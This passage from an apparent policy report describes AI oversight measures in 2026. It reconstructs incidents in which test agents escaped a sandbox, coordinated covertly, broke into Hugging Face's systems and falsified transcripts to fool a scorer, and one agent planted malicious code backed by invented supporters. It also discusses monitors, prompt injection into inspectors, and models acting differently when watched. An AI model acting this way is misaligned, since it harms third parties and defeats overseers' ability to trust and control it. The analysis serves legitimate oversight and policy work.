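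The designers mostly accept this. Petrie and colleagues point out that if someone uses AI to search for weaknesses in a computer system, a FlexHEG cannot detect whether they intend to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. Cankaya and colleagues exclude the question of which workloads to allow from their work on the gateway.

In MIRI's design, AI models called *inspector agents* read the sampled records and look for forbidden uses. An early inspector by Hausenloy and Li could use measurements such as power consumption to tell whether chips were training a model or running one. Deciding whether an agent had permission to send a particular message is much harder. An inspector would need the same written authorisation that Claude Code's classifier often lacks and, like the classifier, would miss some violations. The records could also contain a prompt injection, so an agent that cannot tamper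 with the tap might still influence the inspector through the text the tap records.

Every later check on conduct depends on a complete and accurate record. Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed a set of transcripts, and METR's reviewers had only Anthropic's report to work from. If network taps had hashed all the traffic from the test machines, an outside auditor could have checked whether the transcripts accounted for all of it and whether anyone had changed them. Once someone else held the hashes, a rogue agent couldn't have deleted them, even if it deleted its own log.

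This reply is sound, but it applies mainly where someone has a reason to falsify the record. A hash can show that data is missing but can't restore it. The record also covers only the data centre, so it would include a command that an agent sent to another company's server but not everything the server did in response. In Philadelphia, nobody had tampered with the evidence. Anthropic took about two months to find and report the tip, and nobody would have read it sooner if the log had been more secure.

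### Who holds the keys

MIRI's design divides control between the verifier, who holds the hashes, and the prover, who holds the data and any keys needed to decrypt it. The auditing computers can require signatures from both sides before running a program. Neither side can then secretly change what the audit looks for, although either could block an audit by refusing to sign.

The hashes could reveal secrets if each covered too little text. A model typically chooses each token from about 200,000 options, so if every token had its own hash, the verifier could compute all 200,000 hashes in advance and match them to the recorded ones to read the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by hashing a hundred packets together, which gives too many combinations to try.

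Control of a FlexHEG is more dangerous because the device can stop the chip. Its owner could set the rules, or a group of states could set them jointly. Under one option, each device would have to install an update about every three months or stop working. Whoever signed the updates could then shut down a country's AI chips by withholding its updates.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge "significant potential for abuse" in a worldwide system of this kind. Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule, so that none can use the rules for its own political ends. They also argue that FlexHEGs without enforcement would give states no new coercive power, since a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. But they underestimate the effect of making surveillance easier. A government that now needs investigators to search a company's records could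 instead send one program to every data centre.

In both designs, most of the protection comes from the parties' distrust of each other. A verifier cannot read the prover's data because the prover would object, and a state cannot add a self-serving rule because its rivals would refuse. The AI's users have no such veto, yet MIRI's design would require the prover to keep their conversations, or be able to reproduce them, for as long as the audits need them. If a government and an AI company both wanted to search those conversations for political dissent, they could both sign a program to do so.

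## Reconstructing what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment got onto the internet and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's computers recorded the agents' actions and written reasoning, but the company took more than a week to realise that its agents were responsible.

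The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

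### From the first warnings to disclosure

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note on an internal service to ask other agents for a missing file | – |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and getting online |
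| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the internal service | An alert led staff to the ExploitGym tests, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop them |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents brought the service down | OpenAI found that agents had controlled the service, and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI restarted the tests |
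| 11–13 July | The break-in | Hugging Face detected the agents and shut them out |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced the attack, without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | After a security alert, OpenAI began to stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, told Hugging Face and then told the public |
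| 23–25 July | – | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives |
| 26 August | – | OpenAI and METR published separate reports |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. People at OpenAI noticed that something was wrong in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but the decision-makers did not have full information. The staff who responded on 27 June traced the activity to agents using an internal service as a message board. According to OpenAI, the people who led the response a week later did not recognize that the board existed or why it mattered. They closed the route that agents had used to take control and approved a restart, and agents were back online soon after midnight on 8 July.

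On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's systems and had no obvious link to Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the link on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigation also found OpenAI's server name, so the two companies could compare their evidence.

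In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the agents' activity on OpenAI's systems, but Hugging Face had detected, stopped and announced the attack on its own systems before OpenAI knew of any connection.

OpenAI also needed time to act on the alert. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and OpenAI began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and created a new administrator account.

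### Reasoning that nobody was reading

The agents' written reasoning often revealed what they were doing. In examples published by OpenAI, one agent described using a leaked credential against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and kept considering it. Another called the break-in "clearly unethical" and declined to take part.

OpenAI already had monitors, AI models that read this kind of reasoning and flag misconduct. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI revised the monitors after the incident, so the ones it had in July might have done less well. An alert also would not have guaranteed a response, since staff had investigated one on 27 June and let the tests continue.

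The new rules deal with that second problem. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging serious misconduct. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop the agents.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's count of roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about 290 an hour. If people took an hour to pause a group of agents working at that rate, the agents could take another 290 actions in the meantime. OpenAI eventually aims to have software shut agents down automatically in severe cases.

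Other companies have had similar problems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and a large amount of non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escaping from test environments, inventing results and trying to cover their tracks. The count can include only incidents that somebody noticed. Two months later, OpenAI's monitoring looked extensive but did not cover a set of tests that launched tens of thousands of agents.

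### Six days on the premises

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders investigate. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, including some the investigators already had.

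To test whether the larger set was complete, they chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts had gaps, so the set covered only a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. Both sets of data came from OpenAI, but to hide an agent the company would have had to remove it from both.

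People could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. Many contained several million tokens. Even one million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, enough to read about three.

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR found that it made errors, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it summarised a deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attempt was malicious. METR did not catch the model lying but was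 not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Having another company's model read some of the same transcripts would have provided a partial check.

Safety filters also hindered the investigations, because they can't easily distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one. Commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers. The company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. METR also ran into OpenAI's filters, and OpenAI removed them. Without that kind of help, an investigator with access to every record could still have had no practical way to read them.

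### What the investigators established

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR concluded that roughly 1,200 used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents gave one another assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents that joined the attack recognised that it was outside their assignment, but took part because they thought it would help the others.

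The investigation also changed the explanation of why the agents did it. In July, OpenAI wrote that all the evidence pointed to agents trying to obtain test solutions. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted the answers days earlier and passed.

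The agents attacked another company because of a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would grade them. A developer cannot easily list every such belief in advance, which makes this kind of attack harder to prevent. If the agents had only wanted solutions, keeping the solutions out of reach might have been enough.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, and by early that day every leading coordinator of the attack had stopped. METR thinks something outside the agents probably shut them down, but it does not know what. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and nobody has shown that it faded because of a decision by anyone at OpenAI.

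### Transcripts that the agents could alter

Reading the transcripts sooner would have helped only as far as they were accurate. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in what looked like obvious tests of whether they could. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and showed little sign of trying to fool people, but a person reading one of those transcripts would have seen the same false entries.

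OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI's and METR's findings could both be right if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. Neither report settles the question, because METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking it was outside METR's assignment.

METR looked for subtler falsification and found none. A successful forgery might leave no trace in the transcript, so METR could not rule one out, but it considered this unlikely because it would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate skill as well.

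Agents could also have altered the message board. OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the computers it ran on. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thought it unlikely that they had materially changed the copy. It did not have the 19 July transcripts that could have confirmed this.

Hugging Face's own records were better evidence on this point because OpenAI did not control them, although the agents had broken into part of the network that the records covered. Tamper-resistant records of network traffic could have provided a similar check inside OpenAI, but they would not have made anyone read the transcripts before 11 July.

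### Who set the terms

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's planned repairs were adequate.

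OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR was free to describe the scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI limited the published report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred.

Some readers objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that an investigation is not independent if its subject can edit the result. The last objection is overstated, since METR published findings embarrassing to OpenAI and corrected the company's account of the motive. OpenAI also twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps they had identified. But METR acknowledges that while drafting, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It says this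 affected some of its judgment calls, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations, which is one argument for the permanent evaluators that some people have since proposed.

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR listed what a thorough investigation would require. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reports it, with what the investigators received.

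| What METR asked for | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate events | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
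| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

The largest gap in the evidence is probably that investigators could not run the model. Transcripts can show what the agents did in July, but investigators would need to run the model to find out whether it would do the same with a solvable task or a clearer instruction. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had encrypted it after the incident. Encryption was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous system, but it also prevented experiments that could have explained the model's behaviour.

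OpenAI studied the training records itself and reports that the more complex kinds of cheating became more common during one training run, and that unauthorised communication between agents became more serious. METR did not check these findings.

### A smaller case in Britain

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that its own tests had gone wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

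These agents did not break out of anything, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. As with the false police tip in Philadelphia, the agents went beyond an authorisation that nobody had fully written down.

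The activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed at AISI for up to three days, until general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run within an hour of the alert, whereas OpenAI took five and a half hours just to begin. AISI had far fewer agents to stop, and could review all 122 runs afterwards with automated scans and expert reading. It is now introducing real-time monitoring that can block actions during a test, and plans an outside review by METR.

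In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code. SC Media reports that a 24-year-old member of the public had warned the maintainer, and that the agent then used a fake account to discredit him.

This person-by-person check worked far better than the approval prompts in Anthropic's study, where testers allowed 86% of the planted commands. The maintainer had one proposed change to consider, from a stranger, and could take as long as necessary to decide. The agent's speed made no difference because the code could not enter the project without the maintainer's approval. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". If the maintainer had been less careful, other people might have installed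 the code before AISI knew anything was wrong.

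## Laws and plans of 2026: powers to slow AI and powers to inspect it

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, two US House members introduced a bill to ensure companies can switch off their most powerful AI systems. The European Union already had a law on human oversight of AI, although its main duties had not yet taken effect. In September and November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan to slow the whole industry and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The American bill deals almost entirely with stopping AI systems, while the EU's law and Amodei's plan also give people some power to check them.

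### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department had issued an export control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, because it had concluded that their safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. One of Lieu's arguments for the bill is that the government had to improvise with a trade rule that left it no option between doing nothing and shutting the models down completely.

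The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) fall on a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing at market prices, offers that system to others (for instance, through a website), and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

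Such a company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also lists the ability to throttle the system. But in the bill itself, throttling is one of several milder measures that the Secretary must consider requiring, along with disabling a single capability or moving users to an earlier version.

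The government could issue an order after any of four kinds of incident:

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its safety restrictions without permission or gaining access to its own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

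None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses.

The Secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and could then order any proportionate response, up to a shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. At the higher rate, penalties could reach $500 million, equal to the revenue threshold, in 25 days.

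The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected chair of their caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Who would know when to use the switch?

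Three of the four kinds of incident involve no damage, so the government could order a shutdown before anyone was hurt. But somebody would first have to notice that the system had acted outside its authorisation, and the bill doesn't require anyone to be able to do that. A company must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but has no duty to monitor its systems, so a company that monitored less would have fewer incidents to report.

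The department could demand documents and investigate, but it would need some reason to start. After an order, it would have to verify that the company had obeyed. That audit would establish whether the system had stopped, but it would provide little evidence about whether other systems were behaving as authorised.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a supporter of the bill, argues that developers who can "monitor and shut down their agents" will release products faster and win more customers. The bill requires the ability to shut agents down but not the ability to monitor them.

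Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack, among other events. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a structured test and used a model OpenAI had not released. Excluding ordinary red-teaming makes sense because researchers would look for dangerous behaviour less eagerly if each discovery counted as an emergency. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which hardly fits agents operating on another company's servers. But it does not define "other structured testing", so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that the exclusion still applied. Lawmakers could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system under test affects anything outside the test.

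Congress has dealt with inspection mainly in other bills. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would bar states from adding duties in those areas, although Trahan has since outlined a version that would let states keep stronger laws. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

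### Oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 14 concerns *high-risk* systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants, assess credit or manage critical infrastructure. The *provider*, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

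- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The first three abilities are for checking the system, and the last two are for acting on the results. Article 14 therefore requires that someone be able to notice when a system goes wrong, which the Kill Switch Act does not. Other articles support this requirement. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

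Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition cameras. Except in some policing and border control cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is workable for a few matches a day, but under the same rule the 1,200 agents in the earlier calculation would need 1,200 reviewers on duty, two for every action.

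For other high-risk systems, the law does not specify how a person should detect anomalies in work that is too fast to follow. The survey of coding-agent users suggested that awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives a better answer by calling for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and for mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. A recital creates no duty, but courts use it to interpret the articles.

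A rule in an agent's prompt would probably not meet this description, but permission software outside the model would. An operator could reasonably argue that an agent running at full speed is under effective oversight if it has such software and a person who reviews what the software blocks and can stop the agent. No court has yet decided this.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. Anna August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, notes that the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems also starts only in December 2027. Even then, most coding agents and office assistants will fall outside the high-risk category.

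The European Commission has had separate powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents from the companies that provide them and, if those are not enough, evaluate the models itself. It can demand access through a model's programming interface or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

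Unlike METR at OpenAI, the Commission doesn't need an invitation. But an evaluation shows what a model tends to do in tests, and an operator needs to know what particular agents did at work. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute whether a test falls under that exception if its agents get onto the internet.

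### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, calls for a slowdown because of two developments. AI had begun to speed up the work of building better AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

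The title of Mowshowitz's essay *The Pacing of the Frontier* echoes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and interprets pausing as stepping on the brakes, and pacing as refusing to attach a rocket engine to the car unless someone can turn it off. He also quotes a commenter who had no idea how anyone would measure the speed limit.

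Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments. Third, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

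*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a link between capability and safety. According to a summary in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the testers could block public releases and internal training, and a company could not train or deploy a model past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

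The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company that has built a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei suggested a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, might receive the power to decide when a pause is necessary.

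Anthropic has begun with a smaller version. It has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January.

| | Power to slow or stop | Power to check | Applies to internal tests? | Status in early December 2026 |
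|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Government can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Company must report incidents it knows about | No | In committee |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Overseers can override or stop the system | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies | Mostly no | Applies from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | Commission can evaluate a model | Mostly no | In force |
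| Amodei's plan | Wait of 60 to 90 days; testers can block training or release | Mandatory tests and embedded evaluators | Yes | Proposal, with a smaller version at Anthropic |

### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that methods of checking AI need time to catch up with it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a capable agent deceives or escapes. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

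According to Parekh, Anthropic's 14-day rule still allows safety and security work with a new model during the wait. People who build monitors and search for weaknesses can therefore use the strongest available model before those who build its successor.

Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days, and evaluators need 150 days to learn how to check each one. The evaluators then fall another 60 days behind with every model. Adding a 60-day wait to each cycle would let them keep up, but a 14-day wait would not. If AI assistance then doubled the company's speed, so a model arrived every 45 days, the necessary wait would rise to 105 days unless the evaluators also became faster.

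These numbers are invented, but such an acceleration is possible. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This is a good reason to let an agency lengthen the wait. A real wait would also add less than its full length to each cycle, because the company's researchers could keep working with its older models.

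Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly short. If an AI that nobody can stop is six model generations away, waiting 14 days at each generation would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the one to two extra years that Amodei wants. Häggström wants AI companies to stop altogether, whether or not their competitors do. Amodei argues that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

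A delay does not ensure that anyone uses the time well. Anthropic's delay let it move staff to security and monitoring and helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to Amodei. That figure is evidence of work done, but we can't tell from it how serious the issues were, or whether Anthropic is now better at detecting an agent that exceeds its authorisation. More time may not solve some problems at all. For example, a checker given another ninety days still would not know what a user meant by "clean up my branches".

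The wait also needs verifying. A company's engineers might use a new model to repair a program that filters data, and the repair could help both safety research and the next model. Somebody would have to decide which uses the rule forbids and then check that none happened. Amodei accepts this and describes the embedded evaluators as the key to making any commitment on pace verifiable.

In September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei partly addresses this in his November essay by calling for a law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes with approval Amodei's arguments that states should be free to go further than the federal rules in most areas, and that complying with those rules should not protect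 a company from lawsuits.

### Would competitors accept inspection more easily?

Emre Kazim agrees with much of Amodei's diagnosis but expects only the first of the three September steps to survive competition. In SiliconANGLE's *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026), he argues that companies in a market that rewards speed can tolerate inspection, because it requires them to reveal more of what they do. Pacing would require them to do less, which goes against every company's incentives and against the impulse of scientists and engineers to find out what is possible. Agreement between governments would be harder still, because nobody has settled who would choose the right pace or decide that a country had broken the agreement.

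Kazim has a business interest in this conclusion. Holistic AI's profile *Emre Kazim* describes him as co-founder and co-chief executive of the company, which sells AI governance software. A policy built on inspection would probably create more demand for such software than one built on waiting. In an earlier article from January, Kazim (2026) argued that people cannot keep up with AI and should let AI govern AI, while they set standards and boundaries and take responsibility for the results. Because the inspection he has in mind would rely on AI, it would need checking too.

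His argument is still serious, and Anthropic's conduct partly supports it, because competition limited how far the company would slow down alone but did not prevent it from slowing at all. Amodei recommends at least 60 days for everyone but has adopted 14 for his own company. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has described even a six-week delay as "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic still delayed its next model, and it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow.

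Kazim's historical example also weakens his argument. He opens with SALT I, the 1972 arms control agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons. Neither would take the other's word, so each used its own satellites and other technology to verify that the other was keeping to the limits. Each side accepted the limits because it could check them this way. Inspection made restraint possible between rivals, which is roughly what Amodei hopes evaluators will do for AI companies.

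Inspectors also can't avoid the question of restraint for long. If they find that agents are exceeding their authorisation and nobody knows how to prevent it, someone has to stop the agents or accept the risk. Competitors may welcome an inspector who only writes reports, but one who can block a release is likely to meet as much resistance as a waiting period would.

Britain is also seeking an international agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would promote during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks are forms of inspection, so even governments that reject a common speed limit might agree on them. The compact is still a proposal, and "independent checks" could mean anything from a questionnaire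 to a permanent team with access to a company's records.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

Anna August, a professional AI auditor, also doubts that companies or countries will slow down. She describes reviewing a university's chatbot in 2026 that answered general questions about dates and organisation. It had started opening students' personal records, which it did not need. Engineers noticed this in the access logs and fixed it, but did not officially document the incident because no rule required it. The chatbot did nothing further with the data, so nobody was hurt.

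In this case the system clearly exceeded its authorisation, and none of the laws described above would have revealed that. A chatbot for general questions is far from high-risk under the EU's rules, and even for a high-risk system, a harmless near miss would not count as a serious incident. August observes that what outsiders learn about an AI system's failures usually depends on the goodwill of its developers.

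August proposes that companies be required to register frontier models before deploying them, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and accept independent audits of testing environments as well as released products. None of these requirements would slow an AI system down. The audit requirement would fill the largest gap in the American bill, and would have given an auditor a right to look at OpenAI's tests before July. August also has a professional interest, since compulsory audits would mean more work for auditors.

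A regulator learns from registration that a model exists and whom to ask about it, but not how the model's agents behave. It learns more from incident reports, if someone detects the incidents. August reports that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were said to be investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If a regulator received 20,000 reports and spent an hour on each, it would need about 11 people for a year. That is manageable because the work grows with the number of known incidents, not the number of actions agents take. But a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would reward poor monitoring, as the 15-day deadline in the Kill Switch Act might. Audits would therefore have to test whether the company's monitoring could find incidents.

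### Can auditors keep up?

Amodei's plan and August's both rely on auditors, and Krywko reports several doubts about them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to the people who do the work. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role without one. Such experts are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too.

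Embedded evaluators get the access to people that Chiodo considers essential, but they may lose their independence as they befriend the staff and become reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Regulators could reduce this danger by moving evaluators between companies every year or so, though evaluators would then know less about how each company works.

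Anthropic also keeps the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from what its evaluators publish. Amodei has promised that the company will not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. An agency that could read the unredacted version could check whether Anthropic had kept the promise.

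A model may behave differently for an auditor. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory led by Jacob Steinhardt, found that leading models adapt to the person they think they are talking to. They tended to answer the same tasks more cautiously when they believed that person worked at an AI laboratory, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change harder to detect. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it does not think anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that random samples do not help people anticipate new problems. Records of real work would meet Chiodo's concern, but meeting Steinhardt's would also require experiments.

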